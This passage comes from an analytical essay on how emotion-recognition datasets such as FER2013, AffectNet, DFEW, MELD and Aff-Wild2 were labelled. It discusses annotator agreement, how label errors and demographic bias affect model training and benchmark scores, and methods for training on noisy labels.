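The images in FER2013 came from Google searches. *Challenges in Representation Learning* (Goodfellow, Erhan and colleagues, 2013) describes how the dataset's makers combined 184 emotion words, such as "blissful" and "enraged", with words for gender, age or ethnicity, and kept the first 1,000 images from each search. People then rejected images whose label looked wrong, and the organisers sorted the search words into seven categories. The dataset contains 35,887 greyscale images, each 48 pixels square, of which 8,989 are labelled happy and only 547 disgusted.

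Each FER2013 label is a search word that a person accepted. Goodfellow and colleagues do not report how many people checked each image or how often the checkers agreed. The checkers probably had many labels to correct, judging by AffectNet, which used the same kind of search. Among images that Mollahosseini and colleagues found with fear words, annotators labelled 4 per cent fearful and 29 per cent happy. Among those found with disgust words, they labelled 2.7 per cent disgusted and 33 per cent happy. The FER2013 checkers also judged a label already attached to the image, and it is easier to accept a doubtful "fear" than to choose "fear" unprompted.

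Ian Goodfellow, one of the contest's organisers, found that people were about 65 per cent accurate on FER2013 and 68 per cent accurate on 1,500 photographs of his laboratory's members acting out the same seven expressions, each with a margin of 5 points. He concluded that any label errors in FER2013 do not make the task much harder for a human. The comparison is weak support for the labels, because the acted photographs had no label errors but may have been hard to classify for another reason, which the paper acknowledges: the laboratory's members may have been poor actors.

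*Reliable Crowdsourcing and Deep Locality-Preserving Learning for Expression Recognition in the Wild* (Li, Deng and Du, 2017) describes RAF-DB, a dataset of about 30,000 web photographs that people labelled about 40 times each. Li and colleagues filtered out unreliable labels with expectation-maximisation, an algorithm that estimates the right label for each image from the current weight of each labeller, re-estimates each labeller's reliability from how often they gave that label, and repeats both steps until the answers settle. This removes people who click at random, but it can also reduce the weight of someone who consistently reads faces differently from the majority. Li and colleagues found that many of the faces showed a mixture of emotions.

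AffectNet is much larger and has far fewer labels per image. Mollahosseini and colleagues queried three search engines with 1,250 terms in six languages and collected over a million faces. They hired 12 people at the University of Denver, trained each on 600 images in three sessions, and had them label about 450,000 photographs with an emotion and values for valence and arousal. Because of time and cost, only one annotator labelled each image, except for 36,000 that two annotators labelled independently.

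The two annotators chose the same category for 60.7 per cent of those 36,000 images. The 11 categories included "none", "uncertain" and "non-face", and the annotators agreed well on images with no usable face. Such images made up a fifth of the whole set. If they made up the same share of the double-labelled images, the annotators agreed on only about 55 per cent of the rest. If the overall mix of labels was also the same, kappa for all 11 categories would be about 0.5.

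Agreement also depended heavily on the emotion. When one annotator chose "happy", the other did too 80 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for fear and 51 per cent for neutral. One annotator's "fear" was the other's "surprise" 15 per cent of the time, which fits the overlap between the expressions predicted for those two emotions. Annotators agreed less than 10 per cent of the time on the "none" category, meant for states such as boredom or confusion.

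The valence and arousal ratings are not an independent check on the emotion labels. The annotation software set a permitted region for each emotion, for example positive valence and an arousal between −0.2 and 0.5 for happiness, and warned annotators who chose a point outside it. Annotators could override the warning, but it must have made the two kinds of label agree more often. The correlation between two annotators' valence ratings was 0.82 over all the images and 0.95 where they had also chosen the same emotion. Cardia Neto, Ferrari and Berretti (2026), in *Revisiting Emotions Representation for Recognition in the Wild*, still found many images whose emotion label and valence-arousal values were inconsistent, and replaced the single labels with distributions.

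### Films, television and online video

DFEW consists of clips from more than 1,500 films. Jiang, Zong and colleagues (2020) paid dozens of students to watch films and cut out moments that showed one of seven expressions (the six basic emotions and neutral). The students could take at most 20 clips from a film and earned a bonus for rare expressions such as disgust and fear. Twelve annotators, hired through a crowdsourcing company and trained for the task, then labelled the 16,372 clips, and ten of them voted on each clip. A clip received a single label only if more than six of its ten votes agreed. That left 12,059 clips, of which only 146 were labelled disgust, despite the bonus.

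The reported kappa is 0.70 for all the clips and 0.63 for the clips with a single label. These figures cannot both be right. Pairs of annotators agree at least as often on any clip with seven or more votes for one emotion as on any clip with six or fewer, so leaving out the latter clips should raise kappa. If 0.63 is correct for the single-label clips, kappa for all the clips could be at most about 0.57. The two figures may have been swapped.

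*MELD* (Poria, Hazarika and colleagues, 2018) takes its dialogues from EmotionLines, an earlier dataset based on the television comedy *Friends*. The EmotionLines crowd workers had read only the transcripts and reached a kappa of 0.34. For MELD, three graduate students labelled about 13,000 lines again, this time with the video clips, and kappa rose to 0.43. For example, the EmotionLines workers agreed only that Chandler's line "This guy fell asleep!" was not neutral, whereas the students could see and hear that he was angry. In other cases the words convey the emotion and the face adds little. A system that sees only faces therefore has to predict labels that people based partly on what they heard.

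MELD also labels sentiment as positive, negative or neutral, with a kappa of 0.91. For every emotion except surprise, Poria and colleagues derived the sentiment from the emotion label, so joy always counts as positive and anger as negative. The annotators had to judge only whether each surprise was positive or negative, so the kappa is not evidence that they agreed closely about the scenes.

EmoryNLP also uses *Friends*. It has no video and is included here only because researchers often test conversation systems on it alongside MELD. In *Emotion Detection on TV Show Transcripts with Sequence-based Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zahiri and Choi (2017) had four crowd workers label each of 12,606 lines. They started with 37 emotions, but kappa between two workers was only 0.008, so they cut the list to seven: joyful, peaceful, powerful, scared, mad, sad and neutral. Kappa rose to 0.14. Zahiri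 and Choi expected a low figure because emotion is subjective and the workers had no sound or pictures.

Aff-Wild2 consists of 558 YouTube videos of 458 people, about 2.8 million frames in total. Many of the videos were found by searching for "reaction". They show people opening presents, watching trailers, giving speeches or auditioning for roles, so the expressions are a mixture of spontaneous and performed. Four annotators, all computer scientists who worked on face analysis, rated the newer half for valence and arousal (Kollias and Zafeiriou, *Aff-Wild2*, 2018). They followed written instructions with a list of emotional cues. They watched each video to the end, rated it with a joystick on a second viewing, and corrected their ratings on a third.

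Kollias and Zafeiriou smoothed each annotator's ratings with a filter that replaces every value with the median of those around it, then averaged the four. They tried several filter widths and chose 30 frames, or one second, because it gave the highest correlation between annotators. Smoothing raised the average correlation from 0.60 to 0.63 for valence and from 0.58 to 0.60 for arousal. The filter removes the tremor of a hand on a joystick, but also any real change that lasts less than about half a second. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the mean of four such raters has a reliability of about 0.87 for valence, so the averages are a fairly dependable record of how these four people saw the videos. But the annotators shared a profession and a list of cues, so the figure is weak evidence of how other viewers would rate the videos.

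Aff-Wild2 uses a stricter rule for action units and expressions. Kollias and Zafeiriou (2019), in *Expression, Affect, Action Unit Recognition*, had three experts label eight action units in 63 of the videos, and three others label the seven expressions in 84. They kept only the labels on which all three agreed and do not report how many frames this removed. The rule favours clear cases. Suppose each coder independently spots a faint brow raise 70 per cent of the time and a strong one 98 per cent of the time. All three mark the strong movement in 94 per cent of the frames where it occurs, but the faint one in only 34 per cent. All three miss the faint movement in another 3 per cent, which stay in the set with the wrong label, and the remaining 63 per cent are dropped.

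Software made some of the labels in these collections. For *Face Behavior a la carte* (2019), researchers trained a network on the hand-labelled part of Aff-Wild2 and another database, then used it to label all the other videos with action units. By 2024, according to *Affective Behaviour Analysis via Integrating Multi-Modal Knowledge* (2024), the competition version had labels for 12 units on about 2.7 million frames. Anyone comparing results on Aff-Wild2 action units therefore needs to know which version the researchers used and whether people or software made the labels.

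EmotioNet, a collection of a million web photographs, relies on software even more heavily. Experienced coders labelled a small part of it with action units, and a program labelled the rest, with an accuracy of about 80 per cent on the hand-coded images. That figure is hard to interpret because accuracy can be high even when a program misses rare units. EmotioNet derives its emotion categories from the action units by rule, so a face with AUs 1, 2, 12 and 25 counts as "happily surprised" even if no viewer described it that way. In later papers, Mollahosseini and colleagues put the number of hand-coded images at 100,000, Kollias and Zafeiriou at 50,000 and Jiang and colleagues at 25,000.

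| Benchmark | Who is shown | Who labelled it | Agreement | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CK+ | 123 people posing | FACS coders | mean kappa 0.82 at the peak | movement |
| FER2013 | people in web photographs | checkers of search words | none reported | perceived emotion |
| AffectNet | people in web photographs | one of 12 annotators; two for 36,000 images | 60.7 per cent | perceived emotion |
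| DFEW | film actors | ten trained annotators per clip | kappa 0.63 or 0.70 | perceived emotion |
| MELD | television actors | three graduate students | kappa 0.43 | perceived emotion |
| EmoryNLP | none (script only) | four crowd workers | kappa 0.14 | emotion read from the words |
| Aff-Wild2, valence and arousal | people in online videos | four computer scientists (newer half) | correlations 0.63 and 0.60 | perceived emotion |

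The agreement figures come from different statistics, so the table cannot rank the sets.

### Acted scenes

If an actor in a DFEW clip plays a man who hears an intruder and the annotator picks "fear", the label is right about the character and may well be right about how the scene comes across. But the actor whose face was recorded may have been concentrating, bored after repeated takes, or pleased with how the scene was going. Some actors do work themselves into the emotion they are playing, and the improvised dialogues in IEMOCAP were meant to encourage something similar, but the labels there also come from people who watched the recordings.

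Jiang and colleagues defend the use of films by arguing that films imitate real life, so actors show the expressions people make in ordinary situations. Films do imitate real lighting, camera angles and hands in front of the face, which is what computer scientists mean by data "in the wild". It is doubtful that they imitate real expressions as well, because a film actor has to make an emotion readable to an audience in a few seconds. The earlier evidence from actors' photographs suggests that even actors depart widely from the predicted expressions, but there is no reason to think they do so in the same way as people who are not performing.

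Researchers easily go from calling expressions "in the wild" to calling them "spontaneous". *ARPGNet* (2025) describes AFEW, a set of clips from films and sitcoms, as including "spontaneous expressions", although AFEW stands for "Acted Facial Expressions in the Wild". A reader who knew the set only from that description would think the people in it felt the emotions they showed.

It is also unclear which photographs collected from the web are posed. Mollahosseini and colleagues excluded stock-photo sites from AffectNet because the poses there look unnatural, but people also smile for family photographs. About 146,000 AffectNet images are labelled happy, and the team thinks there are so many because people prefer to publish pictures in which they look positive. Many of these images probably show people smiling for the camera.

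In a few older laboratory datasets, the people filmed rated their own emotions. In DEAP, 32 participants watched one-minute music videos and rated their own valence and arousal. In RECOLA, 46 participants rated themselves before and after working on a task by video call, and six observers also rated the recordings. Valence labels in DEAP therefore describe felt emotion, while those in Aff-Wild2 describe perceived emotion. Georgiou and colleagues reserve the term "facial expression recognition" for predicting what a face displays, and note that the annotators of AffectNet, Aff-Wild2 and DISFA judged displayed behaviour.

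### One label for many frames

In DFEW's single-label set, each of the 12,059 clips has one label for its full length. About a third of these clips are shorter than two seconds, but 2,269 last more than five. Suppose a film character opens a door, looks surprised for one second and then smiles for three, and seven of the ten annotators choose "surprise" because that moment is the most striking. The label is a fair summary of the clip. But if a developer trains on single frames and copies the label to each of the clip's 100 frames, 75 frames of a smiling face will be labeled "surprise" in the training set.

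Developers can reduce this error by training on whole clips. Jiang and colleagues condensed each clip into 16 frames and trained the network on all 16 with the clip's single label, so that it could learn which frames mattered. Other researchers treat clip labels as weak supervision, meaning labels that apply to an item as a whole but not necessarily to each part of it. With either approach, the labels don't specify when the surprise occurred, so they can't be used to check whether the network found the right second.

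In MELD, each emotion label applies to one line of dialogue, which lasts 3.6 seconds on average. Poria and colleagues took the start and end times from the subtitles, where one caption often covers two speakers. In one scene, the lines "Chris says they're closing down the bar." and "No way!" shared a 2.7-second caption, so each line's label would also have covered the other speaker's line. The team separated the lines with a program that aligns words with sound, which left "No way!" with about one second. But the camera does not always show the speaker. If it cuts to a listener during an angry line, a system that uses only the images receives the listener's expression with the label "anger".

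Aff-Wild2 avoids the problem by labelling every frame, but these labels carry less information than their number suggests because neighbouring frames are so alike. The 403,758 frames labelled with expressions come from 84 people, and the variety of the examples depends much more on the number of people and moments than on the number of frames. Each rating also reflects more than its own frame. The annotators knew how each video ended before they rated its beginning, their hands lagged behind what they saw, and the smoothing blended each second with its neighbours. Someone rating a still frame from the middle of an argument, without knowing how it ended, might well choose a different value.

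*ARPGNet* trained the same network to predict one emotion per clip for AFEW, where clips last up to seven seconds, and one per frame for Aff-Wild2. Both datasets have a "happiness" category, but in AFEW the label means that viewers judged the clip to be happy, while in Aff-Wild2 it means that three experts agreed that a single frame, a thirtieth of a second of video, showed happiness.

### The votes behind a label

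In DFEW, a clip that all ten annotators labelled "sad" gets the same single label as one that seven labelled "sad" and three labelled "neutral". Jiang and colleagues also publish the votes, so others can tell the two clips apart. But their standard test uses only the 12,059 clips with a clear majority. It leaves out the other 4,313 (26 per cent), on which annotators were most divided, so it makes emotions in films look more clear-cut than they did to the annotators.

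Three students labelled each line in MELD, and the majority label was kept. The published kappa and the mix of labels imply that all three agreed on only about 40 per cent of the lines, so most labels were chosen by two of the three. On 89 lines each student chose a different label, and Poria and colleagues dropped those lines and the dialogues they came from. One of the dropped lines is "Or, call an ambulance.", which one student labelled angry, one surprised and one neutral.

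In 24 per cent of the lines in EmoryNLP, the four workers split two against two or gave four different answers, leaving no majority. For these lines, Zahiri and Choi used the answer of the worker whose other labels came closest to the majority. As a result, the published label for 1,184 lines, 9 per cent of the total, was chosen by only one worker.

The usual case was probably little better. Zahiri and Choi report that three of the four workers agreed on 46 per cent of lines, and that only two agreed, with the other two each choosing a different label, on 24 per cent. Those shares imply that two randomly chosen workers would agree 38 per cent of the time, but the article reports 29 per cent. The two shares may have been swapped, since exchanging them gives 31 per cent. If so, about 70 per cent of the labels in EmoryNLP had the support of at most two of the four workers.

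Most AffectNet images have a label from only one annotator. Mollahosseini and colleagues made the test set from the 36,000 images with two labels, and its final labels hide many disagreements. Where the annotators disagreed, the team used the label that matched the original search word. This is reasonable because the annotators did not know the search word, so it works as a weak third vote. It settled 29.5 per cent of the disagreements, and for the rest the team chose one of the two labels at random. About 10,000 images, or 28 per cent of the test set, therefore have a randomly chosen label.

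Newer datasets use more annotators per clip or face. FERV39k has 30 annotators per clip. Of the two datasets described earlier, EmoNet-Face-HQ has four ratings per face and Chehre has about 30.

### Labelling MELD and EmoryNLP again

One way to check whether low agreement in an old dataset came from careless annotators is to have new people label the same lines. Ben Khalifa, Bezançon and colleagues (2026) did this in *Exposing Weaknesses in Emotion Recognition in Conversations*, using 200 lines each from MELD, EmoryNLP, IEMOCAP and DailyDialog, a collection of written everyday conversations. The samples included every emotion in each dataset. Four people chose one emotion for each line from that dataset's list, and the researchers counted the original label as a fifth annotator's. They then averaged Cohen's kappa over the ten possible pairs of annotators.

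| Dataset | Kappa when first published | Kappa in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| MELD | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| EmoryNLP | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| IEMOCAP | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| DailyDialog | not compared here | 0.29 |

For MELD and EmoryNLP, new annotators working eight or nine years later agreed exactly as much as the original annotators had. Carelessness is therefore unlikely to explain the low agreement, unless both groups were equally careless. The annotators had audio and video for MELD, which is probably part of the reason agreement was higher than for EmoryNLP. Four of the ten pairs of labels include the original label, so the new figures do not come entirely from the new annotators.

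Agreement was lowest on EmoryNLP and, within the datasets, on the rarer emotions. At least four of the five labels matched on only 35 per cent of lines, and most of those lines were neutral. Usually no more than three annotators agreed on fear, disgust, sadness, or EmoryNLP's "peaceful" and "powerful". Agreement on the last two was already low in 2017, when all four workers agreed on only about 1 per cent of the lines. Zahiri and Choi thought that people confused them with neutral, which is plausible, because it is hard to say what marks a line in a comedy as peaceful.

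Part of this pattern would appear even if people guessed. In MELD, about 48 per cent of lines are neutral. If five people labelled lines at random and used "neutral" that often, at least four of them would agree on it for about 16 per cent of lines, but four would almost never agree on "fear". In EmoryNLP, where 30 per cent of lines are neutral, the same calculation gives about 3 per cent, so chance explains much less there. Counting matching labels therefore exaggerates the difference between neutral and the rare emotions in MELD, though chance is unlikely to explain all of that difference.

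To see why people disagreed, Ben Khalifa and colleagues marked 100 lines from each dataset for features such as whether the speaker's intention was clear, whether the line had more than one purpose, and whether it contained an emotional word. Lines on which only two or three of the five labels matched tended to have unclear or competing intentions and no emotional words. A simple program that used these features predicted the level of agreement correctly for 84 per cent of the MELD lines tested and 58 per cent of the EmoryNLP lines. The test used only about 25 lines per dataset, so the 84 per cent represents 21 correct predictions out of 25 and could easily have been several points higher or lower.

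Ben Khalifa and colleagues conclude that many lines support more than one plausible emotion and should not be given a single label. Disagreement was linked to unclear intentions, which supports this conclusion for lines such as a sarcastic "Great". The support is weaker for EmoryNLP, where categories as vague as "powerful" would produce disagreement even about clear lines. No one labelled the same line twice, so the study cannot show how much of the disagreement was stable.

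## How label errors affect training and test scores

Suppose an annotator labels a frightened face in a web photograph as surprised. If the photograph is in a training set, training pushes the model towards answering "surprise" for similar faces. If it is in a test set, "fear" is scored as wrong and "surprise" as correct. Developers publish the total score on a leaderboard, a public ranking of systems, so readers can't tell which marks came from the annotator's mistake.

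Label errors can also spread to new labels. Chen and Joo (2021), in *Understanding and Mitigating Annotation Bias in Facial Expression Recognition*, note that AffectNet has a second part of about 540,000 photographs, labelled by a network trained on the hand-labelled part. A model trained on the second part is therefore learning from a network's imitation of the 12 annotators' labels.

### Random, face-dependent and shared errors

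Random errors, such as slips by a tired annotator, do not depend on the face. Suppose 80 per cent of the labels on frightened faces say "fear" and the rest are scattered evenly over six other categories, with just over 3 per cent each. "Fear" is still by far the most common label, so a model trained on enough of these faces will predict "fear" every time and be more accurate than its own training labels. Cormack and Kołcz, in *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth*, likewise found that the best email spam filters made fewer errors than the user reports on which they were trained. Using the same reports to score the filters caused problems.

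Face-dependent errors are more frequent on some faces than others, usually because the expression is faint or mixed or the annotator is less used to such faces. In *The Recognition of Cross-Cultural Emotional Faces Is Affected by Intensity and Ethnicity*, Japanese participants judged ambiguous faces less accurately than clear ones, and their accuracy also depended on the ethnic group of the person shown. A model trained on labels from such annotators may recognize broad smiles well and faint ones badly. Its overall accuracy will not show this difference if most test faces are easy.

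Shared errors occur when annotators make the same mistake for the same reason, such as a stereotype. If 60 per cent of annotators write "surprise" for a certain kind of frightened face, the most common label is wrong, and a model trained on many such faces will learn to make the same mistake.

Asking annotators to label the same faces again would help separate random errors from other errors, but researchers rarely do this. Harvey and colleagues cite a count in which 56 of more than 80,000 computational linguistics papers reported such a check.

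### The score of a model judged against imperfect labels

Suppose that every face has one correct label out of *K* categories, that the model's errors are independent of the label errors, and that both kinds of error are spread evenly over the *K* − 1 wrong categories. Let *a* be the model's true accuracy and *q* the share of reference labels that are correct.

The model's answer can match the reference label in two ways. Both can be correct, which happens on *a* × *q* of the faces. Or both can be wrong, which happens on (1 − *a*)(1 − *q*) of the faces, and by coincidence give the same wrong answer, which happens in one out of every *K* − 1 of those cases. Adding the two gives the measured accuracy:

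score = *aq* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *q*) / (*K* − 1)

If there are seven categories, a model is right on 90 per cent of faces and the labels are right on 80 per cent, the model scores 0.72 from faces where both are right plus 0.003 from faces where both give the same wrong answer, or about 0.72 in total. It appears to be wrong on 28 per cent of faces when it is wrong on only 10 per cent. A perfect model would score 0.80, because every wrong label is counted as the model's mistake.

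Under these assumptions a better model still gets a higher score, but each additional point of true accuracy adds only 0.77 points to the score. Test sets also have to be larger. Lam and Stork (2003), in *Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels*, calculated how many imperfectly labelled test items are worth one perfectly labelled item, and found that the number can be surprisingly low. For the model in this example it is about four.

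The formula can also be used to calculate true accuracy from the score, but only if *q* is known. A score of 0.723 implies a true accuracy of 0.90 if 80 per cent of the labels are correct, and 0.85 if 85 per cent are. Dataset makers usually know how often their annotators agreed, which is not the same as the proportion of correct labels.

### Models that repeat the annotators' mistakes

The assumption of unrelated errors is doubtful for emotion recognition, because the people who label the test set are usually the same people who labelled the training set, or people much like them. Suppose 20 of 100 test faces have wrong labels. Four models could then score as follows:

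| Model | Faces it gets right | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| makes no mistakes | 100 | 80 |
| makes 10 mistakes, unrelated to the label errors | 90 | 72 |
| makes 15 mistakes, 10 of them the same as the annotators' | 85 | 85 |
| makes all 20 of the annotators' mistakes and no others | 80 | 100 |

The model that gets the fewest faces right has the highest score, and two of the imperfect models score higher than the perfect one. Unless the model's errors are independent of the label errors, its score is a much weaker guide to its true accuracy. If 80 per cent of the labels are correct, a model that scores 85 could be right on anything from 65 to 95 per cent of faces. It would be right on 95 per cent if it disagreed only with wrong labels, and on 65 per cent if it disagreed only with correct ones. Lam and Stork derived such limits for cases in which the labeller and the model err together.

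The assumption that errors are evenly spread is also false, but this matters less. People confuse fear with surprise far more often than with happiness, and so do models. The weighted baseline network that Mollahosseini and colleagues trained on AffectNet labelled 19 per cent of the surprised faces as fearful and 14 per cent of the fearful faces as surprised. If the model and the label agreed four times in ten when both were wrong, instead of one time in six, the score of the model with 90 per cent accuracy would rise only from 0.723 to 0.728. Scores rise much more when the model and the annotators make errors on the same faces.

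### Scores above human agreement

A model can also outscore people without copying a mistake. If 70 per cent of viewers call a face happy and 30 per cent call it neutral, two viewers chosen at random agree 58 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). A model that always answers "happy" matches a random viewer 70 per cent of the time. It scores higher because it always gives the most common answer, not because it detects more in the face than viewers do.

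Networks passed the human score on FER2013 long ago. Goodfellow and colleagues put human accuracy at about 65 per cent, and *Learning Grimaces by Watching TV* (2016) found 58 per cent on a random sample of 500 images, with large differences between annotators. The winner of the 2013 contest scored 71.2 per cent, and *Facial Expression Recognition with Deep Learning* (2020) cites a later combination of networks that reached 75.2 per cent. *Facial Emotion Recognition* (2021) reports 73.28 per cent for a single network and lists many others above a human level of "~65.5 %". That human level may be an error, because Goodfellow and colleagues report 65.5 per cent as the accuracy of a combination of networks.

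The formula offers one explanation of these results. Suppose a person recognises 80 per cent of the faces correctly and 80 per cent of the labels are correct. The person will score 65 per cent, and a perfect model will score 80 per cent. Nobody knows the real figures for FER2013, but if they were similar, scores in the seventies would be unremarkable. The networks also had an advantage over the human testers, because they had trained on thousands of images labelled in the same way. They could learn what kind of photograph a search engine returns for "enraged" and a checker accepts, whether or not the person in it looks angry.

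Comparing a network's accuracy with human agreement can mislead when the two are measured on different categories. Mollahosseini and colleagues' baseline scored 72 per cent on AffectNet, while their annotators agreed on 60.7 per cent of the double-labelled images. But the annotators chose among 11 categories and the network among only eight. If the double-labelled images had the same mix of categories as the whole collection, the published table of disagreements implies that annotators agreed about 76 per cent of the time when both chose one of the eight. On that estimate, the network scored slightly below human agreement, although its score was also lowered because many disputed test images had labels chosen at random.

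### When no single answer is correct

Both *a* and *q* assume that each face has a correct label. This assumption is mostly reasonable for action units and perhaps for felt emotion, although observers' labels can differ greatly from what a person felt. In Tcherkassof and Dupré's hidden-camera study, a program that always matched people's own reports would have scored only 43 per cent against the observers' labels.

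For perceived emotion, the assumption that at least one of several conflicting labels must be wrong often fails, because viewers who disagree about how a smile comes across can all be right. Su (2024) makes this assumption in *On Truthing Issues in Supervised Classification*, which develops methods for testing models against several unreliable labellers. Cardia Neto and colleagues compare the usual labelling practice to making people call a cyan object either green or blue.

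If 60 per cent of viewers see a job applicant's smile in a clip as happy and 40 per cent see it as nervous, "true accuracy" has no meaning for that clip. When the label comes from one randomly chosen viewer, a model does best by answering "happy", which is right 60 per cent of the time. A model that predicted the exact split would score no higher, because the test accepts only one answer. A low score on such clips may therefore come from a poor model, careless labels or disagreement among viewers, and the score alone is not enough to tell which.

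### A few wrong frames in a rare action unit

Small errors in the human labels can greatly change the F1 score for a rare action unit, because F1 ignores the many frames that neither the detector nor the coder marks. Suppose a detector is perfect and the human coder marks the start and end of each movement five frames (a fifth of a second) late. If the lip pressor (AU 24) acts once, for 30 of 1,000 frames, the detector and the coder share 25 marked frames and F1 is 0.83. If the lip corner puller (AU 12) acts once, for 500 frames, the same delay gives an F1 of 0.99.

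Coders who miss frames or mark extra ones cause larger losses. The coders in an earlier example catch 90 per cent of the frames in which a unit is present and wrongly mark 2 per cent of the others. A perfect detector scored against one such coder's labels gets an F1 of 0.94 for a unit present half the time and 0.71 for a unit present 3 per cent of the time. It would still score higher than the second coder, judged against the same labels, in both cases. An F1 of 0.7 on a rare unit could therefore come from an excellent detector or a mediocre one, depending on the coder.

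Labeling errors do more harm in training when an action unit is rare, because false marks then make up a larger share of the examples labeled as showing it. A developer who repeats those examples to balance the training set also repeats the false ones.

### The gender and ethnicity of the face

Annotators may label the same expression differently on different people. Chen and Joo tested this by comparing men and women whose faces showed the same action units. They detected the units with a program called OpenFace, which they first checked on 24,600 images that trained coders had scored. It was equally accurate for both genders, at about 0.86 for the cheek raiser (AU 6) and 0.89 for AU 12. They then counted how often annotators had labeled faces with both units "happy".

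| Dataset | Men labelled happy | Women labelled happy |
|---|---|---|
| AffectNet, hand-labelled part | 77.8% | 86.0% |
| RAF-DB | 80.8% | 90.5% |
| ExpW (web photographs) | 80.1% | 87.0% |

Men were more likely than women to be labeled angry when their faces showed the same action units. Chen and Joo found no significant gap in two laboratory collections and attribute this to the experts who check such images. A simpler explanation is that people in those collections posed on instruction, so the labels mostly reflect the instructions and annotators have little to decide.

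A detector that errs equally often for men and women can still produce a gap between them if one group smiles more, so Chen and Joo are wrong to infer from OpenFace's equal error rates that any remaining difference must come from the annotators. Suppose annotators write "happy" exactly when a person smiles, man or woman, and a detector catches 80 per cent of smiles and wrongly reports a smile on 10 per cent of other faces. If 60 per cent of the women and 40 per cent of the men smile, then 92 per cent of the women whom the detector marks as smiling really are, compared with 84 per cent of the men. This eight-point gap is about the size of the one in AffectNet, and it arises without any annotator bias. OpenFace is not accurate enough to exclude this explanation, since its F1 for AU 6 was only about 0.6.

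Bias probably still accounts for part of the gap. Chen and Joo cite psychological research in which viewers rated women's faces as happier than men's although the smiles were equally strong. Whatever its source, the gap carries over to models. Chen and Joo trained a network on ExpW and tested it on photographs in which the same proportion of men and women, 36.3 per cent, were happy. The network labelled 39.2 per cent of the women and 33.4 per cent of the men happy. They then changed labels in the training set until men and women with the same action units were labelled happy equally often, and the gap fell from 5.7 points to 0.5.

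Changing labels at random puts known errors into the data, so Chen and Joo also tried leaving the labels alone and adding a penalty that trains the network to treat faces with the same action units alike. Over five runs, the average gap fell from 5.9 points to 0.6. Four existing methods for reducing bias left gaps of between 2.9 and 7.6 points. However, the network now relies on the predicted expression for happiness, AU 6 with AU 12, so the penalty can remove a stereotype about women but cannot correct the assumption that people who smile this way are happy.

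Other evidence on gender is harder to interpret. *Gender Stereotyping Impact in Facial Expression Recognition* (Dominguez-Catena, 2022) examined FER+, a relabelled version of FER2013. Women appeared in half of the images but only 36 per cent of the angry ones, and men appeared in 39 per cent of the happy ones. Biased annotators could have caused these imbalances, but so could search engines that return more pictures of angry men. *Unmasking LAION-5B* (2026) found the same association between gender and emotion when emotion classifiers labelled images from LAION-5B, a large collection of web pictures. Those classifiers may have learned the association from their own training labels.

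For ethnicity, the findings point in different directions:

- In *Own Race Eye-Gaze Bias for All Emotional Faces*, Asian participants recognised neutral, happy, disgusted and fearful expressions better on White faces than on Asian ones, and sad expressions better on Asian faces.
- In *The Development of Emotion Recognition Skills from Childhood to Adolescence*, participants recognised anger on 93 per cent of White faces, 90 per cent of African American faces, 84 per cent of Latino faces and 68 per cent of Asian faces.
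- *Masking our emotions* found that participants wrongly saw anger more often in White actors than in Black actors.
- *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias* (2025) cites research in schools in which people were more likely to see Black children than White children as angry.

In experiments with posed expressions, a low score for one group may come from how those particular people posed and not from the viewers. The 68 per cent for Asian faces combines 78 per cent for women and 58 per cent for men, a gap that could come from only a few photographs. Chen and Joo found no systematic difference in "happy" labels between ethnic groups, but most of the faces in their datasets were white. The 2025 audit found that models had higher error rates for darker-skinned people and for people seen as non-white. It linked these errors to the small number of such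 people in the datasets, which can harm a model even if every label is right.

### Several raters per face

If annotators err independently and each is right 80 per cent of the time, at least two of three will be right on 90 per cent of faces, and at least six of ten on 97 per cent. Collecting more labels therefore works well against random error, and it need not be expensive. Barsoum, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Training Deep Networks for Facial Expression Recognition with Crowd-Sourced Label Distribution*, put the cost of one emotion label at one or two US cents. Su showed that several mediocre labellers can supply at least as much information as one expert.

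Barsoum and colleagues made FER+ by having ten crowd workers label every image in FER2013. They had first stopped collecting labels for an image once two workers agreed, but found the quality unsatisfactory. To see how many workers they needed, they treated the majority label from all ten as correct. The majority label from three workers matched it on 46 per cent of images, from five on about 67 per cent, and from seven on more than 80 per cent. These figures measure how stable the majority label is, not whether it is right. The groups were probably drawn from the same ten workers, which would inflate the agreement, especially for the larger groups.

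Adding raters does not remove errors that they share, and a majority vote can make those errors more frequent. If 70 per cent of annotators misread a face in the same way, a single annotator's label is wrong 70 per cent of the time. A majority vote of ten annotators is wrong 85 per cent of the time and tied another 10 per cent.

### Training that allows for wrong labels

Developers can also change how a model learns. Most classifiers train on cross-entropy, a penalty equal to −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gives to the reference label. The penalty grows without limit as *p* approaches zero. It is 0.7 when *p* is 0.5, and 4.6 when *p* is 0.01. A mislabelled face that the model had recognised correctly can therefore affect training more than several correctly labelled ones. Georgiou and colleagues describe losses that cap this penalty, which limits the influence of any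 single label. A penalty of 1 − *p*, for example, would be 0.5 and 0.99 in the same two cases.

Other methods estimate which labels to trust. *Faces or Models?* (2026) describes one called Navigating Label Ambiguity, which gives more weight in training to clearly labelled faces than to doubtful ones and adjusts the weights as the model improves. It also encourages the model to give each face and its mirror image the same label. The method reached 89.93 per cent on RAF-DB and 67.06 per cent on the seven-emotion version of AffectNet, ahead of the previous best models on both. Its lead was largest when researchers deliberately added wrong labels or class imbalance.

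Artificial errors of that kind are an easy test, because researchers usually choose them at random and random errors stand out against the correct labels around them. Shared errors are harder to detect. If most frightened faces of a certain type are labelled "surprise", the few labelled "fear" will look doubtful, and a training method that favours the majority pattern may give these correct labels less weight. Faint and ambiguous faces can also lose weight, since models often make low-confidence predictions about them, so the method may neglect the expressions that are most common outside benchmarks.

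None of these methods corrects the labels in the test set. If a model stopped repeating ten of the annotators' mistakes, as the third model in the table above could, its score would fall by ten points. Developers who choose training methods by benchmark score will therefore tend to keep those that preserve shared errors.

### Label distributions and the relabelling of AffectNet

A label distribution records how raters disagreed, which a majority vote discards. If seven of ten raters choose "happy" and three choose "neutral", the training target becomes 0.7 and 0.3 instead of 1 and 0. Cross-entropy loss is then lowest when the model gives 0.7 to happy and 0.3 to neutral.

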